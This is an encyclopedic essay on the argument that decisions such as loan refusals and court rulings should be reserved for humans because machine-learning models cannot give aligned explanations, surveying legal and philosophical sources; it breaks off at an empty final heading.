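# The argument from explanation for a right to a human decisionmaker

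## Human decisions, machine decisions and opacity

The argument from explanation is a case for leaving certain decisions to people, made in legal philosophy and technology policy. Its defenders hold that whoever decides a court case, a loan or a welfare claim owes the person affected an explanation. They argue that the machines now able to make these decisions cannot explain them, so a human must decide. The law professor Courtney Cox named these "Arguments from Explanation" in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026). Cox counts them among the strongest arguments for a human decisionmaker but rejects them.

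Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $20,000 loan. She fills in an online form, and the bank's software adds her credit history. A machine-learning model uses this information to estimate the chance that she will default. The bank doesn't lend to anyone whose estimated risk is above 10 percent, and hers is 12 percent. No employee looks at her application. She receives a refusal within a minute and writes back to ask why.

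### Written rules, trained models and language models

Lenders have long scored applicants with a table of points. Each answer on the form earns points, a clerk or a simple program adds them up, and the lender compares the total with a pass mark. The program follows rules that a person wrote, and anyone with the table can redo the sum.

A scoring table need not be sensible. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, reproduce part of a real American scorecard that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants earned 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 points for a year and a half to about three and a half years. They could not earn 39 again until they had stayed seven and a half years. It is hard to see why a newcomer should outscore someone who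 had stayed three years, but an applicant with the table could at least look up her own points.

Nobody writes the rules of a machine-learning model in this way. The developers collect records of past borrowers, say 500,000 of them. Each record holds a list of inputs, x (income, debts, length of employment, missed payments), and a known outcome, y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. They then pick a type of mathematical function that computes the risk of default, f(x), from the inputs x using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that bring f(x) close to y across the whole collection. Typically the computer starts from random weights, computes f(x) for a batch of records, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats. The developers stop when the error on a separate set of test records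 no longer falls.

In the simplest case the function is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, which a standard formula converts into a probability between 0 and 1. With ten inputs the model has about ten weights and is little harder to follow than the scorecard. A neural network arranges such sums in layers, with a nonlinear step between them. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, so a single entry on the form affects the score through a great many paths. Another common type of model, the random forest, consists of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The computer builds each tree from a random sample of the records, and the forest's output is the result that most of the trees give.

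The bank's staff still decide what counts as a default, which records and inputs to use, and where to put the cut-off. But they do not choose the rule that connects this applicant's entries with her 12 percent. The search produced that rule, which captures correlations among past borrowers. Training does not test whether, for instance, a short time in a job causes people to default.

Real credit models have often been easier to understand than the one used by the bank in the example. Selbst and Barocas reported in 2018 that American lenders appeared to avoid very complex models and to favour inputs with an obvious bearing on default, such as past payment history, probably because federal law requires lenders to explain their refusals.

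Unlike the scorecard and the scoring model, a language model produces prose. Developers train it on a vast body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Given the applicant's file and an instruction to decide, it produces a decision and several fluent paragraphs of reasons, while the scoring model produces only a number. Judges in Shenzhen, China, already revise opinions drafted by a language model, according to a study Cox cites.

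When a language model makes a decision and gives reasons for it, it generates both word by word, using what can be many billions of weights. The stated reasons can contribute to the decision only if they come first, because the model then computes the decision from text that includes them. Even then, something else in the applicant's file may have had more influence than any stated reason. A bank could also keep its scoring model for the decision and use a language model only to write the refusal letter. The language model would have the file and the score but no information about how the scoring model combined the entries, and its letter could still be persuasive.

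### Secrecy and technical opacity

A decision process is opaque when people who want to know how it works either cannot see its workings or cannot understand them. The applicant's bank may be unwilling or unable to answer her.

Unwillingness to disclose is the older source of opacity. Selbst and Barocas distinguish secrecy about whether a scoring system exists from secrecy about how it works, and firms have some respectable reasons for the second kind. A good model costs money to develop, and a firm keeps trade-secret protection only if it restricts access. Applicants who knew the rules might also tailor their forms to them. The developer of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, has cited trade secrecy for withholding how the program computes its scores, even though American judges have been given those scores at sentencing. Disclosure removes this kind of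 opacity, and a court or legislature can order it. Reading the disclosed code takes training, but an applicant can in principle hire someone who has it.

Technical opacity survives disclosure. Imagine that the bank hands over everything: the training code, the 500,000 records, the full list of weights. An expert could recompute the 12 percent to the last decimal place and still have no usable account of how the applicant's entries produced it. Selbst and Barocas call this inscrutability, meaning that the rules are too many, too complex and too dependent on one another for anyone to grasp. (They keep a separate word, nonintuitiveness, for a rule that people can state but whose relevance nobody can see.)

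Selbst and Barocas identify four mathematical properties that make a model easier to follow. In a linear model, each extra $1,000 of income changes the output by the same amount. In a monotonic one, a change in income always pushes the output in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a model of low dimension has few inputs. Taylor's scorecard lacked all four properties, but it was still small enough for a patient reader to follow. In a network with several hundred inputs, the effect of income may depend on the applicant's debts, the age of her accounts and dozens of other entries at once. Selbst and Barocas adopt the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's test of whether a person can run the model in her head and get the right output, at least for changes in a few of the inputs. Even the people who built the model may be unable to do this.

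The argument from explanation depends heavily on the kind of opacity involved. Secrecy gives no reason to prefer a human, since a loan officer can withhold reasons as easily as a software firm, and the remedy is the same in both cases. An argument for human decisionmakers needs a kind of opacity that is inherent to machines. Yet secrecy may cause more of the harm in practice. Cox quotes the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba, who in 2020 called the habit of invoking trade secrecy "the primary obstacle to transparency". An applicant who gets no explanation will usually not know whether the reason is secrecy or the machine's inherent opacity.

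### Operative and justificatory reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants "specific reasons", and they may not simply reply that the applicant missed the qualifying score. Selbst and Barocas list the 24 reasons on the government's sample form, which include "no credit file", "length of employment" and the one the bank ticks in this example, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

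Cox distinguishes two kinds of reasons the applicant could have meant when she asked "why?" Operative reasons are the features and logic that actually produced the decision. Justificatory reasons are the features and logic that someone offers to show that the decision is right. Low income is a good justificatory reason, because a lender may fairly turn away a person who cannot afford the instalments. Whether it was also an operative reason depends on how her score was computed. If income hardly affected the score, and most of the 12 percent came from three changes of address in two years combined with the hour of night at which she sent the form, then the bank has justified its decision but misdescribed how it was made.

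Because of this mismatch, she may spend a year raising her salary, apply again and be refused again, while a neighbour on her old salary gets the loan. She lacks what Cox calls an aligned explanation, one in which the justificatory reasons are also the operative ones.

People can also give justificatory reasons that hide their operative ones. A judge might rule against a litigant because of the litigant's clothes, then write an opinion that cites only the statute. Cox concedes that "reasons" is an anthropomorphic word to use of a machine, which has only inputs and a computation, but keeps the word in order to compare human and machine decisions.

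Even an honestly completed form does not fully state the reasons that determined the decision. The official commentary on the American rule lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, so the notice identifies only some of the inputs. It can also be hard to decide which factors to name. Taylor imagined a scorecard with eight items and an applicant who misses the pass mark by a single point. Any improvement on any item would have got her approved, so the lender could list all eight as principal reasons. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the rule, thought that listing more than four was unlikely to help, so the lender has to choose among equally true reasons.

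### A right to an explanation and a right to a human decision

A right to an explanation is a claim to know why a decision came out as it did, whether a person or a machine made it. A right to a human decision is a claim to have a person decide one's case, or review or replace a machine's decision. The loan applicant could have either without the other. The bank could send her a full and accurate account of how the model arrived at 12 percent without any employee having looked at her file. Or a loan officer could read her file carefully and refuse her in one line that doesn't explain why.

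Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, give people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22 separately gives them a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The argument from explanation is an attempt to derive a claim to a human decisionmaker from a claim to an explanation.

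*The right to human decision* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms that the right takes in current proposals. One is review, in which the machine decides and the applicant can contest the result before a person with the authority to change it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows the appeal of review. A woman in Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into it.

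Under an opt-out, the applicant can ask for a human from the start. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), said that people should be able to choose "a human alternative" to automated systems, at least "where appropriate". Huq reads Article 22 as a broad opt-out too.

Under exclusion, the law bars machines from a whole class of decisions, so neither side can choose between a human and a machine. The EU's AI Act prohibits some government uses of AI. A weaker version dates back to a 1978 French law that prohibited relying solely on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. That law is the earliest instance in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*.

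The right has wide support, though often only in ethics guidelines. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the right.

These forms would offer different things to someone who wants an explanation. A loan officer who reviews the refusal can give reasons for upholding or reversing it, but understands the 12 percent no better than the applicant does, and an officer who merely defers to the score adds nothing she can use. Opting out removes the model only from her own case, while exclusion removes it from every case, including those of applicants who would have preferred a quick automated answer without reasons.

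All of this assumes that we can tell a human decision from a machine decision, which is harder than it sounds. Huq defines a machine decision as one produced by "a purely automated process". A bank could escape that definition by paying someone to glance at each score and sign, and the applicant would notice no difference. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs ways of protecting human agency beyond a human in the loop. Huq thinks disputes about a human decision are really about when people take part, since they always take part at some stage. Human staff set the 10 percent cut-off, but they did so before the applicant filled in her form, and they cannot tell her why her entries came to 12.

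## Why people are said to be owed an explanation

The argument from explanation begins with the premise that the bank owes the refused applicant an explanation of its decision. Lawyers tend to find this obvious. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that a right to explanation appeals to regulators because giving reasons plays a large role in law. But legal custom is a weak reason to burden every lender, and philosophers and legal scholars have looked for better ones. The reasons they offer call for different kinds of explanation, since one that helps the applicant plan her next application may not help show that the bank broke the law.

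### Reasons as commitments

In the 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer observed that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because she has been in her job for less than a year. That reason applies to everyone who has been in a job for less than a year, so people may now expect the bank to treat the next such applicant in the same way, though it is not absolutely bound to. If it lends to a man with the same income and debts who started work eight months ago, she can ask what the difference was. If the bank had refused her without giving a reason, it would not have committed itself to treating later applicants in any particular way.

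Having to commit to a reason may also improve the decision, since a loan officer who must state one has to consider whether the bank could accept it in other cases. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe a similar hope that judges will deliberate more and keep closer to the legal rules if they have to write down their reasons and answer for them.

Committing to a reason has a drawback, because the decider states it before seeing all the cases it will cover. Schauer's later book, *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), retells a 1958 dispute between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but read literally it also keeps out a working army truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial, which is absurd. A bank that hastily announces a reason for a decision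 can likewise commit itself to absurd results in cases it did not foresee. Schauer thought that deciders are sometimes right not to give reasons, and Katz and Zamir note that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons or without any.

This ground requires a general statement from someone with the authority to hold the institution to it. The statement can leave out most details specific to the applicant.

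Others appeal to respect. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that officials respect people as agents by giving them adequate reasons, and fall short of this when they rely on inscrutable predictions. They also worry that society loses something as public life gradually becomes less explainable to the people living it. To show this respect, officials have to address the applicant as someone who can weigh reasons and answer them when they explain a decision.

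### Due process and the chance to contest

In American law, due process requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away certain important interests. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examines what happened to this guarantee when agencies handed decisions to computers. Their programs ended people's Medicaid and food stamps, identified parents who supposedly owed child support, and kept travellers off aircraft. The problems Citron describes came largely from rules that programmers wrote by hand, long before agencies had language models.

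Due process begins with the agency giving its reasons for what it intends to do. A woman who learns only that her food stamps will stop doesn't know whether to bring payslips, a lease or a birth certificate to the hearing, and may not ask for a hearing at all. If she does go, the official may presume that the computer is right. An expert witness could explain the program's logic, but Citron expected courts to find this too expensive under the Supreme Court's balancing test for how much process a person can demand (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, 1976).

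Citron found two further problems that a better-worded notice would not fix. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each small decision that went into a result (an audit trail). Programmers also routinely changed the rules while translating them into code, creating new policy that neither the public nor elected officials had seen. Looking back on the same period, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) adds that some systems cut off people's benefits without explanation, and that the lack of audit trails made those decisions hard to challenge. Due process therefore calls for an explanation of the particular case that identifies which rule the program applied and to which facts, and that comes early enough for the person to prepare a challenge.

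In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions made by companies as well as governments. People need an explanation because they can't effectively challenge a decision without knowing its basis. Kaminski had earlier found "a version of algorithmic due process" in the GDPR, as quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025), Metikoš and van Domselaar base explanation rights for people whose judges use opaque AI tools on the ability to contest decisions.

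How much someone needs to know depends on what she wants to contest. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates a decision-maker's norms, including how much risk of error to accept, from the decision-maker's beliefs about the person. If the loan applicant accepts that her risk is 12 percent but argues that a bank should not turn people away at 10 percent, she needs only the policy and the bank's defence of it. If she disputes only the 12 percent estimate, she needs to see the entries the model used and, if they are all correct, some account of how they led to that number.

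### Acting within an institution

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest moral argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Vredenburgh follows T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what powerful people may do at their own discretion. Such a limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

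Vredenburgh argues that people are owed explanations because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, adjust their conduct to them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. In the opening example, from Kafka's *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. He could not have avoided the offence and cannot answer the accusation. The right applies equally to opaque bureaucracies that use no computers, such as Kafka's court. It covers hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods people need.

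To have a say and to correct mistakes, people need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. To adjust their conduct, they need a causal explanation, which states the rule and what generally leads to the result it rewards. The bank would tell the applicant that it lends up to an estimated risk of 10 percent, why it chose that limit, which broad factors it considers, and that people with steady work and modest debts tend to repay. It would not have to tell her exactly what produced her own estimate of 12 percent.

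Vredenburgh expects the objection that people need to know why *this* decision came out as it did, and gives two replies. The first is that knowing how a system works in general can be enough to correct its mistakes. Robodebt, the Australian government's system for detecting overpaid welfare, assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they were out of work and claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct their own debt notices without learning how the system had handled their file. The second reply is that a single decision rarely reveals discrimination. American regulators look at patterns instead. As a rule of thumb, they treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects members of a protected group at less than four-fifths of the rate for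 the most successful group, and the employer must then justify the practice.

The cost condition creates a dilemma. A detailed explanation may be too hard for most people to use, a simple one may be false, and tailoring one to each person would be prohibitively expensive. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules and free expert help in applying it. Caseworkers in Indiana's welfare offices used to give this kind of help. After the state automated the system, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which signature they had missed.

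Some processes may be too complex even for an honest summary. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque process that keeps people from learning how to meet its rules. When the institution distributes benefits, she accepts rougher explanations. She treats credit as an entitlement, so the bank in the example might have to give up its model, though it could presumably use a simpler one.

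### Trust after consent

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from the consent people give when they hand over their data. The applicant ticked a box before the bank scored her. At that point the bank could explain in general how its system worked, but nobody could tell her what the system would infer about her or what else a company might do with the data. Kim and Routledge cite the example of a father who complained to the American retailer Target that it was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. She was pregnant, and Target had inferred this from her online activity.

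They argue that a customer's consent to unforeseeable uses is incomplete unless she has some assurance that she can trust the company. The company's readiness to explain itself afterwards gives her that assurance in a way that nothing else does, so she has a right to the explanation. Someone the company has wronged can use the explanation to seek redress, and any customer can use it to decide whether to leave.

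Kim and Routledge think the explanation should be specific. When David and Jamie Hansson applied for the Apple Card in 2019, he received a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, said it did not make decisions based on gender. Kim and Routledge's view is that Jamie Hansson should have been told which features the system used and how they produced such a gap.

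The argument's weak step is the claim that nothing else gives the same assurance as an explanation. People rely on trials and a regulator's approval when they take medicines whose action they couldn't explain, and a bank could likewise offer outside audits or promise compensation. An explanation may add something to these safeguards, but the argument has to show that they can't replace it.

### When the law asks people for reasons

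All these grounds apply to human decisionmakers too, so one way to test the premise is to see how often the law requires people to explain their decisions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a survey by legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, found that American law requires explanations only in some cases.

| Decision | What the decider must explain |
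|---|---|
| Criminal sentence | The judge must give reasons, so that the defendant can detect and challenge errors |
| Ruling on a request for a hearing | Generally little or nothing |
| Jury's findings | Nothing |
| New policy of a government agency | The agency must explain the change in public |
| Agency's decision under an existing policy | The agency must show only that it did not act arbitrarily |
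| Alleged discrimination | The accused party must answer once there is evidence of intentional bias; for jury selection, jobs and housing, statistics can be enough |
| Design of a product that injures someone | Nothing, because the maker is liable whatever its reasons were |
| Divorce | Nothing, since every state now allows couples to divorce without proving fault |

Doshi-Velez and colleagues find three conditions in cases where society demands an explanation: the decision affects someone other than the decider, knowing about a mistake would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect one. Suspicion can come from an odd result, a decider with something to gain, or an odd input, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. The conditions trade off against each other, so less suspicion is needed when an injury is serious and a court could put it right.

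The law does not require reasons for every grave decision, and the jury is the clearest example. Jurors can send a defendant to prison, and nobody can compel them to say why they believed one witness over another. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report the usual justifications for this. Jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to correct ones, and challenges to their reasoning would overburden the courts and weaken confidence in trials. Product liability law can also protect people without requiring reasons, by making the manufacturer pay compensation. A lender, by contrast, must give reasons for every refusal, even if nobody suspects a mistake.

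Legal practice counts against the premise that people are owed an explanation of every consequential decision. It fits much better with a premise limited to, say, sentencing, credit and the withdrawal of benefits. But legal practice does not settle what morality requires, and some of it is historical accident, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues say.

According to the survey, when the law requires an explanation, the explanation typically has to show whether and how certain factors affected the result. This involves three questions about operative reasons: what the main factors were, whether changing one would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently.

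### The case against a general right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on what citizens can publicly justify to one another, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get the good that people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar policies based on social or natural science. For instance, a government that sets a safe limit for a pollutant may rely on models that few citizens could follow. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered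 to support a right.

The disagreement with Vredenburgh is largely about her second condition, that explanations must protect people better than the alternatives. Her own main example is Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for a series of low-skill jobs that required personality tests. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. No employer had given an explanation, but the friend's information was enough for them to file the complaint, much as Karlan and Kugelberg would expect.

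Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and, given the same evidence, would not see what was wrong with it. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that employers use the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. This is a good reply for an applicant acting alone. But Vredenburgh also wants to give each applicant a free expert, and an expert who collected the rejections of many people like Behm could show the pattern and force the employers to justify their tests. The applicants would not each need an explanation first. For discrimination, then, Karlan and Kugelberg seem to be right that there are better tools than individual explanations.

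Audits can't fully replace explanations for the applicant who wants to qualify next year. An audit may establish that the bank's model is fair and accurate, but it won't tell her whether to pay off a debt or stay in her job. She needs to know the rules, at least roughly, and no other kind of protection supplies them. The Australian case also supports giving explanations. Explaining the whole system was possible and cheap, and it helped people whom the government had failed to protect. A competent audit would have done more good, since it would also have reached people who never heard of the campaign, but people want rights partly because such audits aren't always carried out.

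The two sides are more evenly matched on whether explanation is possible. Vredenburgh accepts that some models allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions, and that a misleading summary can give people an illusion of understanding. She also says that banning all complex processes would lose too much, because accurate predictions can help to distribute goods fairly. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz turn this loss into an objection. They argue that explanations that serve self-advocacy must be true to the decision and open to an independent check. When deciders have to discover the right criteria as they go, those demands make decisions worse, whether the deciders are people or machines. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation by itself, although legality, fairness and trust can support particular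 duties.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The right Vredenburgh defends does not apply when the stakes are low, and she grants that explaining why a benefit was refused achieves little without an appeals process. The two sides still disagree about whether the remaining cases are common enough to justify calling it a right. The argument from explanation does not depend on settling this, since its defenders need the duty to hold only for the decisions they want to reserve for humans.

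### Who needs the operative reasons

Suppose again that the bank's letter cites the applicant's low income, which is a sound justification, although her score came mostly from her changes of address. Whether she still has a complaint matters a good deal to the argument from explanation, because a clerk or a language model can write a sound justification for almost any defensible refusal. The model's opacity is a problem only if the ground for owing her an explanation requires the bank to give the operative reasons.

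She has no complaint if all she can demand is a public justification, and neither does an applicant who disputes only the 10 percent limit. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asks deciders to justify their systems' outputs in terms of the democratic ideal of public reason, roughly, principles that citizens with different values could all accept. Gillis and Simons also put justification ahead of explanation, and would focus on the accountability of whole systems rather than on technical explanations for isolated individuals.

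Schauer's ground also requires the stated reason to govern later cases. An insincere reason can still bind, as when a judge who disliked a litigant's clothes cites a statute and later courts follow the opinion. But if the model keeps scoring applicants by their addresses regardless of the reasons in the bank's letters, the bank has made a commitment that it isn't keeping.

Due process requires knowing how the program reached its decision for some purposes but not for others. An official who hears the case afresh, and applies the law to the evidence, can correct the result without knowing what the program did. But finding the kind of errors that Citron found in the code requires knowing the rule the program actually applied. A notice that cites the statute as the legislature passed it would be a perfectly good justification, yet it would hide the fact that the program was applying a different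 rule to thousands of people.

Vredenburgh's account requires operative reasons, but at the level of the general rule, where an approximation may be good enough. The Australian claimants could correct their notices because the government published the method it actually used. Publishing a more respectable method instead would have misled them, just as the letter about income misleads the loan applicant, and Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful. But she doesn't require the full history of each decision, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) uses her account to support approximate explanations that a separate method produces afterwards.

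Explanations meant to support trust and show respect have to meet the strictest requirement, which is to give the real reasons for a decision. A customer who is refused a loan and discovers that the reasons in the bank's letter had nothing to do with the refusal has less cause to trust the bank than if it had told her nothing. The bank has also failed to treat her as someone who could weigh its real reasons and answer them. Someone who suspects discrimination needs the real reasons too, because a discriminating lender would be expected to offer a blameless justification. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people want for moral reasons is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

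Even a true explanation might leave the applicant with a complaint. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) hold in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they judge, which concern both what they believe about those people and how they act on those beliefs. If the bank failed in those duties by basing its decision on her addresses, it could admit this in an honest letter, but she would still not have received the consideration she was due.

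## From a duty to explain to a human decisionmaker

Even if the bank owes the applicant an explanation, it does not follow that a person must decide her case. The argument from explanation gets to that conclusion by adding a claim about machines and a claim about people:

1. Whoever makes certain decisions owes the person affected an aligned explanation, one whose justificatory reasons are also the operative ones.
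2. Machines capable of making those decisions cannot give an aligned explanation.
3. Humans can.
4. So humans should make those decisions.

Premise 1 requires more than a sound justification or a rough account of the rules, so its defenders have to rely on grounds such as trust, respect and the need to detect discrimination, which call for operative reasons. Cox sets out the argument in order to attack premise 3, and tests it on court judgments, where the case for owing people an explanation is usually thought to be strongest.

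### Why the reasons have to match

Cox traces the demand for alignment to two questions people ask about a decision: "Why is that the decision?" and "How do I know that it is right?" An applicant who asks the first may want a description of how the bank reached its result, a justification of the result, or both. If she asks the second, she wants a way to check the answers. She needs enough technical detail to confirm that the model works as the bank describes and did not malfunction on her file. She also needs to know enough about the inputs and logic the model actually used to be sure that the bank isn't giving a respectable reason in place of an illicit one.

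A good justification and an accurate description won't satisfy her if they concern different reasons. If the bank's letter gives her income as the only reason but her addresses determined the score, the bank has treated her differently from a neighbour with the same income, and she has grounds for a challenge. She can discover this only by comparing the stated reason with the reasons that produced the score.

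### Inscrutable rules and strange ones

If the bank used a large neural network, it has nothing she can compare the letter with. The letter might be accurate by luck, but because the network is inscrutable, nobody can tell whether "income insufficient" was among the actual reasons for the decision.

Now suppose the bank replaces the network with a six-entry scorecard and gives her a copy. She adds up her points and finds that she would have passed if she hadn't lost 15 for sending the form between one and five in the morning. The model is no longer inscrutable, and she knows exactly why she was refused, but she still can't see why anyone should lose a loan for filling in a form at night. Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw police using hairstyles and the distance between people to predict which group in a park would cause trouble.

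The bank can show that night-time applicants in its 500,000 records defaulted more often, but people can dispute whether this justifies the refusal. A lender may say that it is entitled to avoid people who are likely to default, whatever the cause, so the correlation is justification enough. Cox describes the opposing view, that an applicant who can't see how applying at night is connected to defaulting has to take it on faith that a justification exists. Selbst and Barocas think this dispute is about the proper basis for decisions and has little to do with disclosure. The lender's argument has some force for loans but much less in court, where the fact that similar people usually lose is no reason to rule against someone.

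Requiring models to rest on causes wouldn't remove the strangeness. Selbst and Barocas point out that what a person does may depend on mood, sleep, food and much else, so a true causal account can be as baffling as a correlation. People can intuitively recognize rules that are plainly sensible or plainly wrong, but machine learning is most valuable when it finds real patterns that nobody would have guessed. For these patterns, Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Such a record might justify the 15 points, and although people would have to write it, they wouldn't have to decide any loan applications.

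### A model of the model

The bank could keep its network and use a second program to explain it. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that this cannot produce an aligned explanation. Their main example is LIME, a widely used method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016.

To explain one applicant's score, LIME looks at how the bank's model, f, behaves for cases close to hers. It then searches for a simple model, g, typically a short weighted sum, that gives nearly the same outputs for those cases. In symbols, the explanation for applicant x is the g that minimises

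L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, and L measures how badly g imitates f. A common choice for L is the sum, over the nearby cases z, of πₓ(z)[f(z) − g(z′)]², where z′ is a version of z that people can read. The weight πₓ(z) is larger the closer z is to the applicant, so g has to be accurate near her and may be wrong elsewhere. The mathematics doesn't determine how to measure closeness or complexity, so two competent analysts could choose different measures and give the same applicant different explanations.

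Babic and Cohen use an imaginary law school to show how an explanation can mislead. The school admits students on two numbers, their college grade average and their score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Babic and Cohen made up data for 150 students and fitted two models. A simple linear model put 9 students in the wrong group, and a small neural network put 6 there. Suppose the school adopts the network and explains it with a straight line drawn close to the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line and the curve almost coincide around an LSAT score of 165, but they are far apart at 175, where a grade average of about 3.0 is enough according to the line but the network requires 3.4. A rejected applicant with that score who relied on the explanation could raise her average to 3.1 and be rejected again.

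LIME would draw a new line for each applicant, which reduces this error, but Babic and Cohen think it also exposes a deeper fault. In their analogy, a man's date turns him down for being under six feet tall, and a month later he learns that the same person is seeing someone who is five foot eight. They argue that if the reason changes from case to case, it was never the real one. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they deny that the program intends to deceive.

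Their general argument does not depend on the details of LIME. Reasons drawn from a second model are always reasons from a substitute for the model the bank used. If the second model matched the first in every case, it would be the same function, and the bank could have used the readable version instead. If it differs in some cases, it is not the rule the bank applied.

This is convincing about stand-ins, but it shows less about machines, for two reasons. First, different explanations for different people can all be true, because a curved rule weighs the same input differently in different places. An extra $1,000 of income may matter a great deal for an applicant with heavy debts and hardly at all for one with none. Second, the bank can learn true things about its model without building another one. It can add $6,000 to the applicant's income on the form, run the model again and report that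 her estimated risk would have been 9 percent. That answers one of the typical legal questions, whether changing some factor would have changed the result. Babic and Cohen accept that letting people run a model this way has limited benefits. It would still not tell the applicant what logic connects her income with the score, or whether that logic is defensible.

Cox reads Babic and Cohen as saying that the lack of alignment should help determine which decisions to reserve for humans, and when to allow only machines that can provide alignment, even if those machines predict less accurately. Babic and Cohen don't conclude that people have an absolute right to a human decision.

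### Explanation in policing

In the United States, police generally need "probable cause" to search someone. The law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued in *"Plausible Cause"* (2017) that police should have to give an intelligible explanation of why they suspect that person, in addition to showing a high probability. Suppose a program picks people out of a crowd as likely to be carrying illegal guns and is right eight times out of ten. Its tips are more reliable than many hunches, but an officer who relied on one could only tell a judge that the program is usually right.

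The judge needs more than the odds because some grounds for a search are unacceptable even if they predict crime well. Cox quotes Brennan-Marquez's line that explanations "are what allow us to answer" the question of who may be searched "consistently with our values". The example also shows why alignment matters. An officer who searched a man on the program's tip could easily make up a reason afterwards, perhaps that the man looked nervous, and the judge would then be reviewing a reason that had nothing to do with the search.

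In a reply published the same year, Andrew Selbst rejected the idea that explanation is innately human and objected that a demand for "an explanation" is too vague unless it specifies which kind. If the program could list the observations behind its tip, and they made sense to the judge, Brennan-Marquez's requirement would seem to be met even if no human had formed the suspicion. In 2018 Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson looked for other reasons to value human decisions, in case machines came to match people at this kind of judgment.

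### Judges without the right reasons

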